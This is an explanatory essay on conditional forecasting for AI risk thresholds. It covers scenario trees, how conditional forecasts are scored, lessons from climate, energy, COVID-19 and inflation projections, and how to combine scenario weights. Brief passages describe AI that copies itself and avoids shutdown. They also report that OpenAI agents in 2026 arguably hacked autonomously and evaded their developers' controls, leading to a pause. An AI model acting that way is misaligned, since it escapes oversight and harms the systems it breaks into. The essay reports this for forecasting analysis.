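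The Institute asked the superforecasters to consider four high-scoring questions together, about mass deaths, people locked out of daily life, power-seeking and pathogens. Yes or no answers to each give 16 possible combinations. For each combination, forecasters estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%, and forecasters could see the overall risk of extinction their answers implied. Seven of the eight superforecasters responded.

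The forecasters' combined estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. McCaslin and colleagues also drew a simpler tree with only pathogens and mass deaths. The forecasters put the chance of both happening at 2.82%, and if both did, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%.

The starting figure of 0.94% is nearly four times the 0.25% in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues explain that two people had raised their estimates in the months between, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The second person's answer alone contributes 0.6 percentage points to a simple average of the seven answers. But these two changes would raise that average to only about 0.8%, so some of the increase probably comes from how the Institute combined the answers.

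It averaged the probabilities of each combination separately from the risks given each combination, which can inflate the total. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens, while another gives it a 90% chance and sees no risk. If neither sees any risk without the event, their overall risks are 1% and 0%, which average 0.5%. But multiplying the average probability of the event (50%) by the average risk if it happens (5%) gives 2.5%. Weighting each person's conditional risk by the probability that person gave the condition would avoid the problem.

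The number of combinations also limits the size of a tree. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, each needing two estimates. Forecasters can skip most of them by assuming that some questions are unrelated, but if those questions are related, the tree will be wrong.

Two people may want different trees. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which builds on the Institute's work, gives an example. One forecaster believes that competent governments handle every crisis well, so two questions about different crises are almost the same question to him. Another thinks a government can handle one crisis well and another badly, so she needs both questions. The post recommends that each person build a tree and then forecast on the other's, which would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which questions matter. This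 seems like a good way to understand a disagreement, but it makes everyone's answers harder to combine.

The labour needed to build a tree is another limit. The Institute ran over 20 interviews and drafted dozens of questions to produce a tree of four, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for some of the work. There is a little evidence that language models could help. In a blind comparison at a 2023 forecasting conference, attendees judged questions written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 to be more informative on average than those written by other attendees. But according to the same post, the test was very small, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

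### How much disagreement the best questions explain

A good condition can also help two people who disagree, if they agree in advance on what each outcome would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find such conditions. In April and May 2023, 11 experts in the field who thought AI posed a large risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who thought it posed very little. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

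Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to events outside the project, such as policymakers paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

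The best question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. This is close to a hazard threshold. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while years without one would reassure the concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

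The effect is this small because a forecaster can't expect her own forecast to fall on average when she learns the answer to a question. If she did, she should lower it now. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 25%, rising to 35% if some event happens by 2030 and falling to 10% if it doesn't, and gives the event a 60% chance. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, with 5.5% and 0.5% in the two cases, and gives the event a 10% chance. The Institute combines the two probabilities of the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 29%. If that is the event's chance, the expert would end at about 17% on average and the sceptic at about 2%, so the gap would shrink from 24 points to 15.

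If both had given the event the same chance, the expected gap would still be 24 points. The answer to a question is therefore expected to narrow the gap between two people, in percentage points, only to the extent that they disagree about what the answer will be, unless it would reverse which of them is more worried. The 5% suggests that the two groups either expected similar things by 2030 or disagreed mainly about events that neither thought important.

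The project's concerned and sceptical groups disagreed mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, such as whether it would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether it could kill everyone, and whether society would respond well. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

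This is somewhat encouraging for threshold forecasts, because people who disagree enormously about extinction may disagree much less about which capabilities AI will have in a few years. But each group had only 11 people, and questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak for both. The two sides will probably still disagree about the long-term danger after a threshold is crossed.

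The best question was also ambiguously worded. A reader of the Institute's summary asked what counts as an AI avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. It could mean paying for copies of itself on several cloud services, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder. The two groups' agreement on the question's importance could disappear if they interpreted it differently.

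### Networks that start from AI capability

A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it. Risk modellers can use such networks to estimate the chance that an AI capability leads to a catastrophe, instead of asking experts to estimate it in one step. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published cyber risk models of this kind in 2025, which divide an attack into steps and estimate how each step would change with an AI model's benchmark scores.

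In an invented example, an attack on a company has three steps: getting into the network, moving through it and stealing the data. Without AI help, attackers succeed at these steps 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, so 6% of attacks succeed. If AI reaches some capability level, the rates rise to 50%, 60% and 70%, so 21% of attacks succeed. AI also doubles the number of attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, so successful attacks rise from 60 to 420.

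A planner can change one step of a tree and leave the rest alone, which she can't do with a single conditional forecast. If better passwords would halve the attackers' chance of getting in, the 420 becomes 210. She can also see that the increase comes from both more attacks and better ones, and the two may call for different defences.

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links between steps in their trees to be causal, since an event can be a useful warning sign without causing anything. A planner can watch for the events in their trees, but she can't assume that preventing one would reduce the risk by the amount shown.

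The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, apart from any dependence shown in the diagram. Suppose attackers succeed at each of three steps half of the time. If the steps are independent, one attack in eight succeeds. But if half of all companies have poor security and fail at every step, while the other half resist at every step, then half of all attacks succeed. A modeller who assumed independence would underestimate the success rate by a factor of four, even though each of her estimates was correct. She could fix this by adding the quality of a company's security to the network, if she recognised that it affects every step.

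A network that starts from a benchmark score also relies on a proxy, so an error in judging what the score means for a real attacker affects every later step. Dividing the forecast into steps makes that judgment explicit, so an expert on attacks can dispute it without having to forecast AI progress.

### Which questions have resolved

As of December 2026, none of the 15 questions that the Institute's forecasters rated in the main comparison of the two groups had reached its deadline, because the earliest deadlines are in 2030. Among the popular platform questions they rated later, the earliest deadline is 30 June 2027, for whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

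One of the 75 original questions has a deadline of 2026. It resolves positively if at least two of three things have happened: journals with above-average impact have published three review articles written entirely by AI, three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use, or more than 70% of the most cited mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The Institute didn't include this question in the longer survey, so its answer won't help in judging the careful scores.

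The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI may be one of those that can resolve early. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after it has done one of several things, such as hacking autonomously or trying to get around its developers' controls. OpenAI's agents arguably did both in 2026, in the Hugging Face break-in and the incident that led to the September pause, but whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether a pause counts as an attempt to disable the system. Few people took part when Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the Institute's questions to the public. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had 12 forecasters in October 2024. Their median was 70%, compared with averages of 38% for the superforecasters and 54% for the experts.

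If the events of 2026 count as a shutdown, the superforecasters' earlier answers imply that their estimates of extinction risk should rise to about 2.4 times their previous level on average, and the experts' to about 1.4 times. But both groups estimated the effect of a shutdown at any time before 2050. A shutdown within about three years of the survey might alarm them more than one in 2045, or less if it looked like a routine precaution. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, to see whether they change their forecasts as they predicted.

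## How conditional forecasts score once the inputs are known

Evaluators annul a conditional question when its condition isn't met, and they never score it. A forecaster who gives threshold dates for four different compute paths will therefore have at most one of them tested.

Evaluators can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, which leaves them short of data. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions, and each condition has a 20% chance of coming true. On average, only 4 of her forecasts can be scored. If she gives every outcome a 70% chance when the right figure is 50%, she is off by 20 percentage points. In a sample of 4, however, the share of outcomes that happen will typically differ from 50% by 25 points through luck alone, which is more than her error. If all 20 could be scored, luck would typically account for 11 points.

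Annulment also weakens the incentive to think hard about unlikely conditions. If a forecaster says 90% where the right answer is 50%, her Brier score is 0.16 worse on average. But if the condition has only a 5% chance, the question counts one time in 20, and her expected loss is 0.008. She would lose as much by being 9 points off on an ordinary question. A moratorium on large training runs is an unlikely condition, so forecasters may have the least reason to be careful about some of the forecasts governments most want.

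Conditions also tend to come true only approximately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a developer will cross a capability threshold if compute grows fourfold a year, and 30% if it grows twofold. Compute then grows threefold a year, and a developer crosses the threshold. The squared error is 0.16 for the fourfold forecast and 0.49 for the twofold one. Which scenario is closer depends on the scale, since three is midway between two and four by subtraction but nearer to four as a ratio.

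A question writer can avoid partial matches by stating the condition as a minimum, such as "at least 10^28 FLOP". But the forecaster then has to average over runs of every size above the minimum, which reintroduces some input error. Several other fields have judged projections whose conditions came true only roughly, and their records give some idea of how much correcting the inputs helps.

### Climate projections and actual emissions

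Climate modellers project temperature for an assumed path of emissions and don't claim to know which path people will follow. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures measured after each one's publication, up to 2017 or the end of the projection.

They did this in two ways. One was to compare the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. The other was to compare warming per unit of radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Forcing is the input here, and dividing by it allows for emissions that rose faster or slower than the modellers assumed:

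$$\text{implied warming from doubled CO}_2 = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂.

Ten of the 17 projections were statistically consistent with the observed rate of warming, and 14 were after correcting for errors in projected forcing. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which projected about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within measurement uncertainty.

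Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 for a projection that did worse than assuming no warming.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
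| First report of the UN's climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The average score was 0.69 on both measures. The correction raised the scores of eight of the 17 projections, lowered the scores of eight and left one unchanged. Several of the models from the 1970s had looked good because two mistakes offset each other. They left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made their forcing too low, and they assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which made the response too strong. Correcting the forcing fixed only the first mistake, so the response was still too strong.

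The rise from 10 to 14 somewhat overstates the improvement. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, so the corrected comparison has wider error bars and more projections can pass it. Manabe's model passed both tests even though its skill fell from 0.84 to 0.51. The 17 projections also cover the same planet and mostly overlapping decades, so they are far from 17 independent tests. Still, the correction is useful to a planner when a projection's emissions were badly wrong. Someone who rejected Hansen's model because it had projected too much warming would have discarded a fairly good guide to how emissions affect warming.

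The correction works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It fails for Hansen's low-emissions scenario, which kept forcing almost flat after 2000, while actual forcing continued to rise.

### Energy projections with offsetting errors

The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly projection of national energy use. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, examined the agency's main projections since 1982. On average, the projections were off by about 2% up to nine years ahead and about 4% at 10 to 13 years, which looks very accurate.

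Energy use equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. O'Neill and Desai checked the two separately and found that at horizons of ten years or more the agency had projected GDP more than 15% too high and energy intensity more than 15% too low. With errors of exactly 15%, the product is almost right:

$$1.15 \times 0.85 \approx 0.98$$

Replacing the projected GDP with the true figure while leaving intensity alone would turn a 2% error into a 15% error. O'Neill and Desai also conclude that improving only one of the two components would make the consumption forecasts worse. The 15% figure is a simplification, because the agency's model adjusts energy use when GDP changes, and nobody re-ran the model for this study.

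Part of the error in energy intensity may be input error. One of O'Neill and Desai's possible explanations is that the agency overestimated energy prices, which would have lowered projected demand. If so, a projection conditional on both GDP and prices could be corrected for errors in both. Their other possible explanations are that the model misestimated how demand responds to income or overestimated efficiency, and those errors would remain after the correction. Similarly, *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, which covers forecasts from 1982 to 2003, found that low errors in the total hid much larger ones in homes, offices, industry and transport.

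O'Neill and Desai found no evidence that the projections had improved since 1982, even after the agency switched to a more detailed model for its 1994 projections.

### COVID-19 scenarios that were close to reality

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is a closer parallel to AI forecasting because its modellers were projecting a fast-changing process they only partly understood. It released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined high and low assumptions about two uncertainties, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread.

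The organisers of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tried to choose assumptions on either side of the true value, which they called bracketing. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that 14 of the 19 pairs of assumptions they could check had bracketed the true value. They could not check another seven pairs because they lacked adequate data, for example on how far people had followed restrictions. Unanticipated variants made the assumptions inaccurate in seven of the 14 projection rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

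Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant had taken over. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario, or sometimes the two scenarios, closest to what happened. This left 31% of the projections to evaluate.

If wrong inputs had been the main problem, the closest scenarios should usually have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons, one for each of three outcomes in 14 rounds. Some of those 24 must be due to chance, because in half of the rounds two of the four scenarios counted as closest in some weeks. Dropping the weeks after a surprise variant gave an equal or better score more often, in 64 of 84 comparisons. But it also shortened the projections, and shorter projections tend to be more accurate.

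The clearest evidence of mapping error comes from the Delta variant. In two rounds before the Delta wave, the assumptions bracketed how easily the variant actually spread, and in one of them they also bracketed vaccination. Yet these rounds produced the worst projections of the whole project. Vaccine protection faded faster than modellers expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and people changed their behaviour during a lull in cases. The scenarios specified none of these. In the first Omicron rounds the assumptions were again right, and the projections followed the epidemic well for three months.

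The projections scored 39% to 58% better than a forecast that nothing would change. They scored 1.4 to 2 times worse than a forecast reissued continually for four weeks ahead, which used much newer data. The four-week forecast was more useful for deciding how many beds to staff next month, but it couldn't help officials decide whether to vaccinate children, because they needed to compare futures with and without the policy.

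### Inputs that hardly matter and inputs that dominate

When central banks forecast inflation, they have to assume a path for interest rates, which they set themselves. They can assume that rates will stay where they are, follow the path investors expect, or follow the bank's own plans. Forecasts based on the bank's own plans ought to be the most accurate, and those based on constant rates the least accurate.

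*The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) tests whether the assumed interest rate affects forecast accuracy, using the inflation and growth forecasts that the Bank of England has published under both constant and investor-expected rates since 1998. Comparing forecasts that one bank made at the same time removes differences between countries and periods. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also reconstructed approximate forecasts based on the bank's own planned rates, and used inflation forecasts from Brazil's central bank. They found virtually no statistically significant differences in accuracy between forecasts made under different rate assumptions.

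They conclude that evaluators lose little by ignoring the condition when they score such forecasts. That may be true for interest rates, which affect prices only after a delay, so a wrong assumption may add little error within the forecast period. But a test can also find no significant difference because it has too few forecasts to detect one. The study also compared better and worse guesses about interest rates instead of putting in the actual rates, which is a weaker test than Hausfather and colleagues' correction.

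Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national banks of the euro area badly underestimated inflation in 2021. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, attributed around three-quarters of the errors from then until early 2022 to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy prices. The ECB (2024) later found that this share had fallen during 2022, and that the way energy prices passed through to consumers had become a larger source of error. In about a year, errors in the inputs had given way to errors in how the forecasts translated inputs into inflation, although the forecasters were the same and the conditions were largely the same.

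These shares also depend on the ECB's own models, which convert a surprise in energy prices into a surprise in inflation. If the models understate the effect of energy prices, the calculation will count some input error as mapping error.

### Backtests of AI forecasts

The most direct test of this kind for AI is a backtest, which fits a forecasting method to older data and checks it against newer data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran one on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process twice.

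Some methods predicted a model's benchmark score from its pre-training compute and others from its release date, either directly or through one of two general measures of ability, Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer, and PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

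| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues put each test model's estimated compute into the forecast, so the left-hand column shows how well compute-based forecasts did once the input was known. Forecasts based on release date did better in two of the three rows and gave the best result overall.

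A likely reason is that compute and algorithms had both been improving for years, so a release date reflects progress in both, while compute alone leaves out algorithms. None of the six methods used both inputs.

A forecast based on dates assumes that compute will keep growing as it did throughout the data. A backtest from such a period can't show how useful the compute condition is, because the condition matters most when growth changes. If developers halved the growth of compute tomorrow, the date-based forecast would stay the same. The backtest therefore doesn't show that planners should prefer date-based forecasts.

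The comparison is also noisy, because few models are among the best of their time and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues defined the best models separately for each input. For compute, a model counted if no model with less compute had scored higher, and for date, it counted if no earlier model had scored higher. The two columns therefore cover partly different models.

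In a separate test on all 38 models, forecasts from compute had a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for forecasts from release date. This makes sense because companies release small and large models at the same time, so models with the same release date can differ in size. Compute may therefore be the better input for questions about ordinary models, such as what a developer could do while staying under a licensing limit.

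Pimpale and colleagues had to forecast future models from release dates, because developers no longer publish the compute of most leading models. They expected software agents to solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by January 2026 if people put little work into the tools and prompts around the model, and 87% with the best available tools. They expected agents to reach 90% in January 2028 with little work and in March 2026 with the best tools. A question that fixes compute but not the work put into tools and prompts would leave that gap of nearly two years in the forecast.

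The SWE-bench forecast is hard to score. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that solved every problem properly could still score below 90%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from longer reasoning. A miss in either direction could therefore come from the benchmark, effort, reasoning or the forecasting method.

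### How much carries over to AI thresholds

The climate method is probably the hardest to copy for AI. Hausfather and colleagues could divide warming by forcing because physics gives good reason to expect that ratio to stay stable over decades. The equivalent ratio for AI is doublings of the time horizon per doubling of compute, which seems to have risen sharply since 2024 because horizons started growing faster without a matching rise in compute growth. Putting the true compute figures into a 2023 forecast would therefore probably have corrected less than half of its error.

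The COVID-19 projections are a better guide to what can go wrong. Reasoning training disrupted AI forecasts roughly as a new variant disrupted the Hub's scenarios. The named inputs were close to what people expected, but the old relationship between inputs and outcomes stopped holding. From the thirteenth round onwards, the Hub's organisers always included scenarios with a hypothetical immune-evading variant, and no surprise variant invalidated their assumptions after that. AI forecasters could similarly give separate answers for futures with and without another advance as large as reasoning training. Defining "as large as" would be difficult, and with only one or two past examples, nobody has a good estimate of how often such advances happen. Even with the extra scenarios, the Hub's thirteenth round performed poorly because the teams' models disagreed about how immunity fades.

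The lesson from energy forecasts applies almost unchanged to AI forecasts because it is arithmetic. O'Neill and Desai could find the offsetting errors only because the agency had published its GDP figures along with its consumption figures. If a forecaster publishes a threshold date without the compute path behind it, nobody can do the same check.

The shortage of cases is the hardest problem to fix, because a threshold is first crossed only once, while temperature can be measured anew every year. Forecasters could get more practice by issuing conditional forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as the time horizon a year ahead under three rates of compute growth, with an interpolation rule fixed in advance. Repeating these forecasts every few months, as the Hub did with its rounds, would produce several scores before any threshold question resolved. A good record on software horizons would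 still be weak evidence of skill in forecasting biological thresholds, where even virologists misjudged the results of Active Site's trial.

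## Combining conditional forecasts into one judgment

A planner who trusts a forecaster's record will still have a probability for each scenario and a single decision to make. She can combine the probabilities into one by weighting each by how likely she thinks its scenario is. Those weights are also forecasts, usually of spending and politics, and she may have to make them herself.

### Weighting the scenarios

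In this example, training compute either keeps growing at its recent rate or slows down, and governments or companies either do or don't pause the largest training runs for at least six months. A forecaster estimates the chance that some developer crosses a hazard threshold by the end of 2028 under each of the four combinations, and a planner assigns each combination a weight. The numbers are invented.

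| Scenario | Weight | Chance of a crossing | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing, no pause | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Compute keeps growing, pause | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Compute slows, no pause | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Compute slows, pause | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a crossing across the four scenarios is 55%. In the most likely scenario it is 80%, but that scenario has less than an even chance of happening, so a planner who relied on it alone would overstate the risk by 25 percentage points.

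The forecaster may find it easier to give the weights in two steps. She first puts the chance that compute keeps growing at 55%, then puts the chance of a pause at 18% if it does and 56% if it doesn't. She considers a pause more likely when growth slows partly because a long halt to large training runs would itself slow growth.

The four weights add up to 1 because the two conditions, as worded, cover every possibility. Scenarios written as stories seldom do, so the planner should keep some weight for futures that nobody has described. If she reserves 10% and scales the other weights down to match, the described scenarios contribute 49.5 percentage points. The overall probability is then between about 50% and 60%, depending on the probability in the undescribed futures.

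A planner in a hurry might treat compute and policy as independent. Compute keeps growing with probability 0.55 and there is no pause with probability 0.65, so she would give the first scenario a weight of 0.55 × 0.65, or about 0.36, instead of 0.45. With all four weights calculated this way, the overall probability is 54.5%, almost the same as before. The gap between the two answers is the product of two numbers:

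$$\underbrace{(0.45 - 0.55 \times 0.65)}_{\text{how far the conditions go together}} \times \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.50 - 0.45 + 0.20)}_{\text{how far a pause's effect depends on compute}} \approx 0.09 \times 0.05 \approx 0.005$$

The gap is small because the forecasts with a pause are lower by about the same amount whether compute keeps growing (30 points) or slows (25 points). These are differences between forecasts, and the effect of imposing a pause may be larger or smaller. The gap would be larger if a crossing were 80% likely with growing compute and no pause, and 20% likely in the other three scenarios. The planner's own weights would then give 47%, and the independent weights 41%.

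Even in the original example, the shortcut gives the wrong forecast once the planner learns that one of the conditions will hold. If she learns that there will be a pause, her own weights imply that compute has probably slowed as well, and the chance of a crossing falls to 29%. With the independent weights, the probability that compute keeps growing doesn't change, and the chance of a crossing falls only to about 37%.

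### How input error returns

Errors in judging whether compute will slow or a pause will happen affect the 55% total but not the conditional forecasts. A second planner might accept all four forecasts and still put a weight of 0.25 on the first scenario and 0.45 on the last, which gives a total of 43%. Depending on the weights, the same forecasts can produce any total from 20% to 80%.

A mistake in the weights affects the combined forecast only if the scenarios involved have different forecasts. Moving 0.2 of weight from the first scenario to the last changes the combined forecast by 12 points, while the same shift between the two middle scenarios changes it by 1 point. A planner with limited time should therefore concentrate on estimating the probabilities of the two extreme scenarios.

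Asking a body that knows more about the inputs, such as a finance ministry, may improve the weights. But experts on spending and experts on legislation would each give a separate probability, and someone still has to judge how likely the spending and the legislation are to occur together.

### A survey that asked for the weights

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected scenario weights, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts from the same people, including 69 economists. The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

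The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Weighting their median conditional forecasts by these probabilities gives a combined forecast that can be compared with the one they gave directly.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth to 2030, % a year | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
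| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030, % | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2050, % | 25.0 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2050, % | 5.0 | 8.3 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The direct and recombined forecasts for 2050 match almost exactly, but for 2030 the direct forecasts are lower. Part of the reason is that a weighted average of conditional medians need not equal the overall median. A 14% chance of 24.2% raises the average noticeably but the median much less. This can't fully explain the gap in the productivity row, because any one forecaster with those three medians and weights would have an overall median above 2.0%. The rest may come from combining different people's medians.

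Some individuals were inconsistent too. For a few outcomes, the economists gave a range as well as a best guess, both overall and for the rapid scenario. For example, an economist who expects 2.5% growth overall, and 4% in a rapid scenario she gives a 20% chance, must expect about 2.1% in the other scenarios. Even if she had no doubt within either case, the gap between 4% and 2.1% would give her overall forecast a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If she states an overall standard deviation of 0.5, her answers are inconsistent whatever she forecasts for the other scenarios. Karger and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, even after running consistency checks and inviting people to correct their answers.

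Economists also disagreed about the weights. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario 16.8% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. For the rapid scenario, the quartiles were 6.7% and 20%. This disagreement made little difference to expected economic growth. Their median forecasts for the late 2040s were 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall, which implies about 2.3% in the other two. Raising the rapid scenario's weight from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.15 points to expected growth, while the typical economist's range within that scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

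Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would exist. They present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued the reverse. Disagreement about hazard thresholds probably depends much more on the expected pace of progress, because a threshold is itself a level of capability, whereas capable AI affects growth in the 2040s through a long chain of investment, adoption and policy.

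The wording of such questions affects whether the answers can serve as weights. Participants judged which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match. The probability that the panel will choose a scenario is a reasonable weight for it, but the predicted share of panellists who will choose it is not. For example, someone who expects progress to end up closer to the moderate scenario than the rapid one might predict that 40% of panellists will choose rapid, yet think that rapid has almost no chance of winning a majority. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report that introduced its expert panel after critics pointed out an error involving this kind of framing.

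### Why median dates don't average

Forecasters often publish a median date for each scenario, but the average of these dates, weighted by scenario probability, can differ from the overall median. Suppose the median dates in the four-scenario example, seen from the end of 2026, are early 2028, the end of 2028, spring 2029 and the end of 2034. Their weighted average is about March 2030. But the overall median is before the end of 2028, because the chance of a crossing by then is 55%.

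A median depends on how much probability falls before a date, whereas an average also depends on how far away the late dates are. If the median in the last scenario moved from 2034 to 2050, the average of the scenario medians would move four years later, to 2034, but the chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 would stay at 55%. A scenario in which a crossing has less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date to include in the average.

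The right way to find the overall median is to combine probabilities for one date at a time. The planner chooses a year, weights each scenario's chance of a crossing by that year according to how likely the scenario is, and adds the results. She repeats this for other years until she finds the one in which the total reaches 50%. In the earlier example with fast and slow compute growth, the average of 3.2 years is the overall mean, but the overall median is about 2.8 years.

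The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how a conditional median can mislead. In April and May 2026 the Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

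The post's heading mentions a median forecast of AGI by 2050, and a reader could easily take this to mean that experts think AGI is as likely as not by then. But the 2050 median excludes the 20% of futures in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100. With those included, the chance by any year t is

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before } 2100)$$

| Year | Chance, given AGI before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
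|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, so the median falls around 2057. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%.

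If AGI might not arrive, the unconditional median is always later than the conditional one, and the gap grows quickly as the chance of arrival falls. If that chance were 60%, the unconditional median would be the year when the conditional chance reached 83%, which is after 2065. If the chance of arrival were below 50%, there would be no median before 2100. The 2057 figure is approximate because the panellists who expected AGI earliest may also have been the most confident that it would arrive. Calculating an unconditional forecast for each panellist before taking the median would be more exact.

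### When news arrives

A planner who keeps the weights separate from the conditional forecasts can revise either without redoing the other. If news settles a condition, she drops the scenarios it rules out and scales up the remaining weights until they add to 1. If the news is only evidence about a condition, she multiplies each weight by how likely the news was in that scenario, then rescales. Here is how different kinds of news would change the 55%.

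| News | What changes | Overall chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55% |
| A pause is certain | Weights | 29% |
| A spending report that is twice as likely if compute slows | Weights | 48% |
| A test result that is twice as likely if a crossing is coming | Weights and conditional forecasts | 71% |
| 2027 ends without a crossing | Weights and conditional forecasts | 38% |

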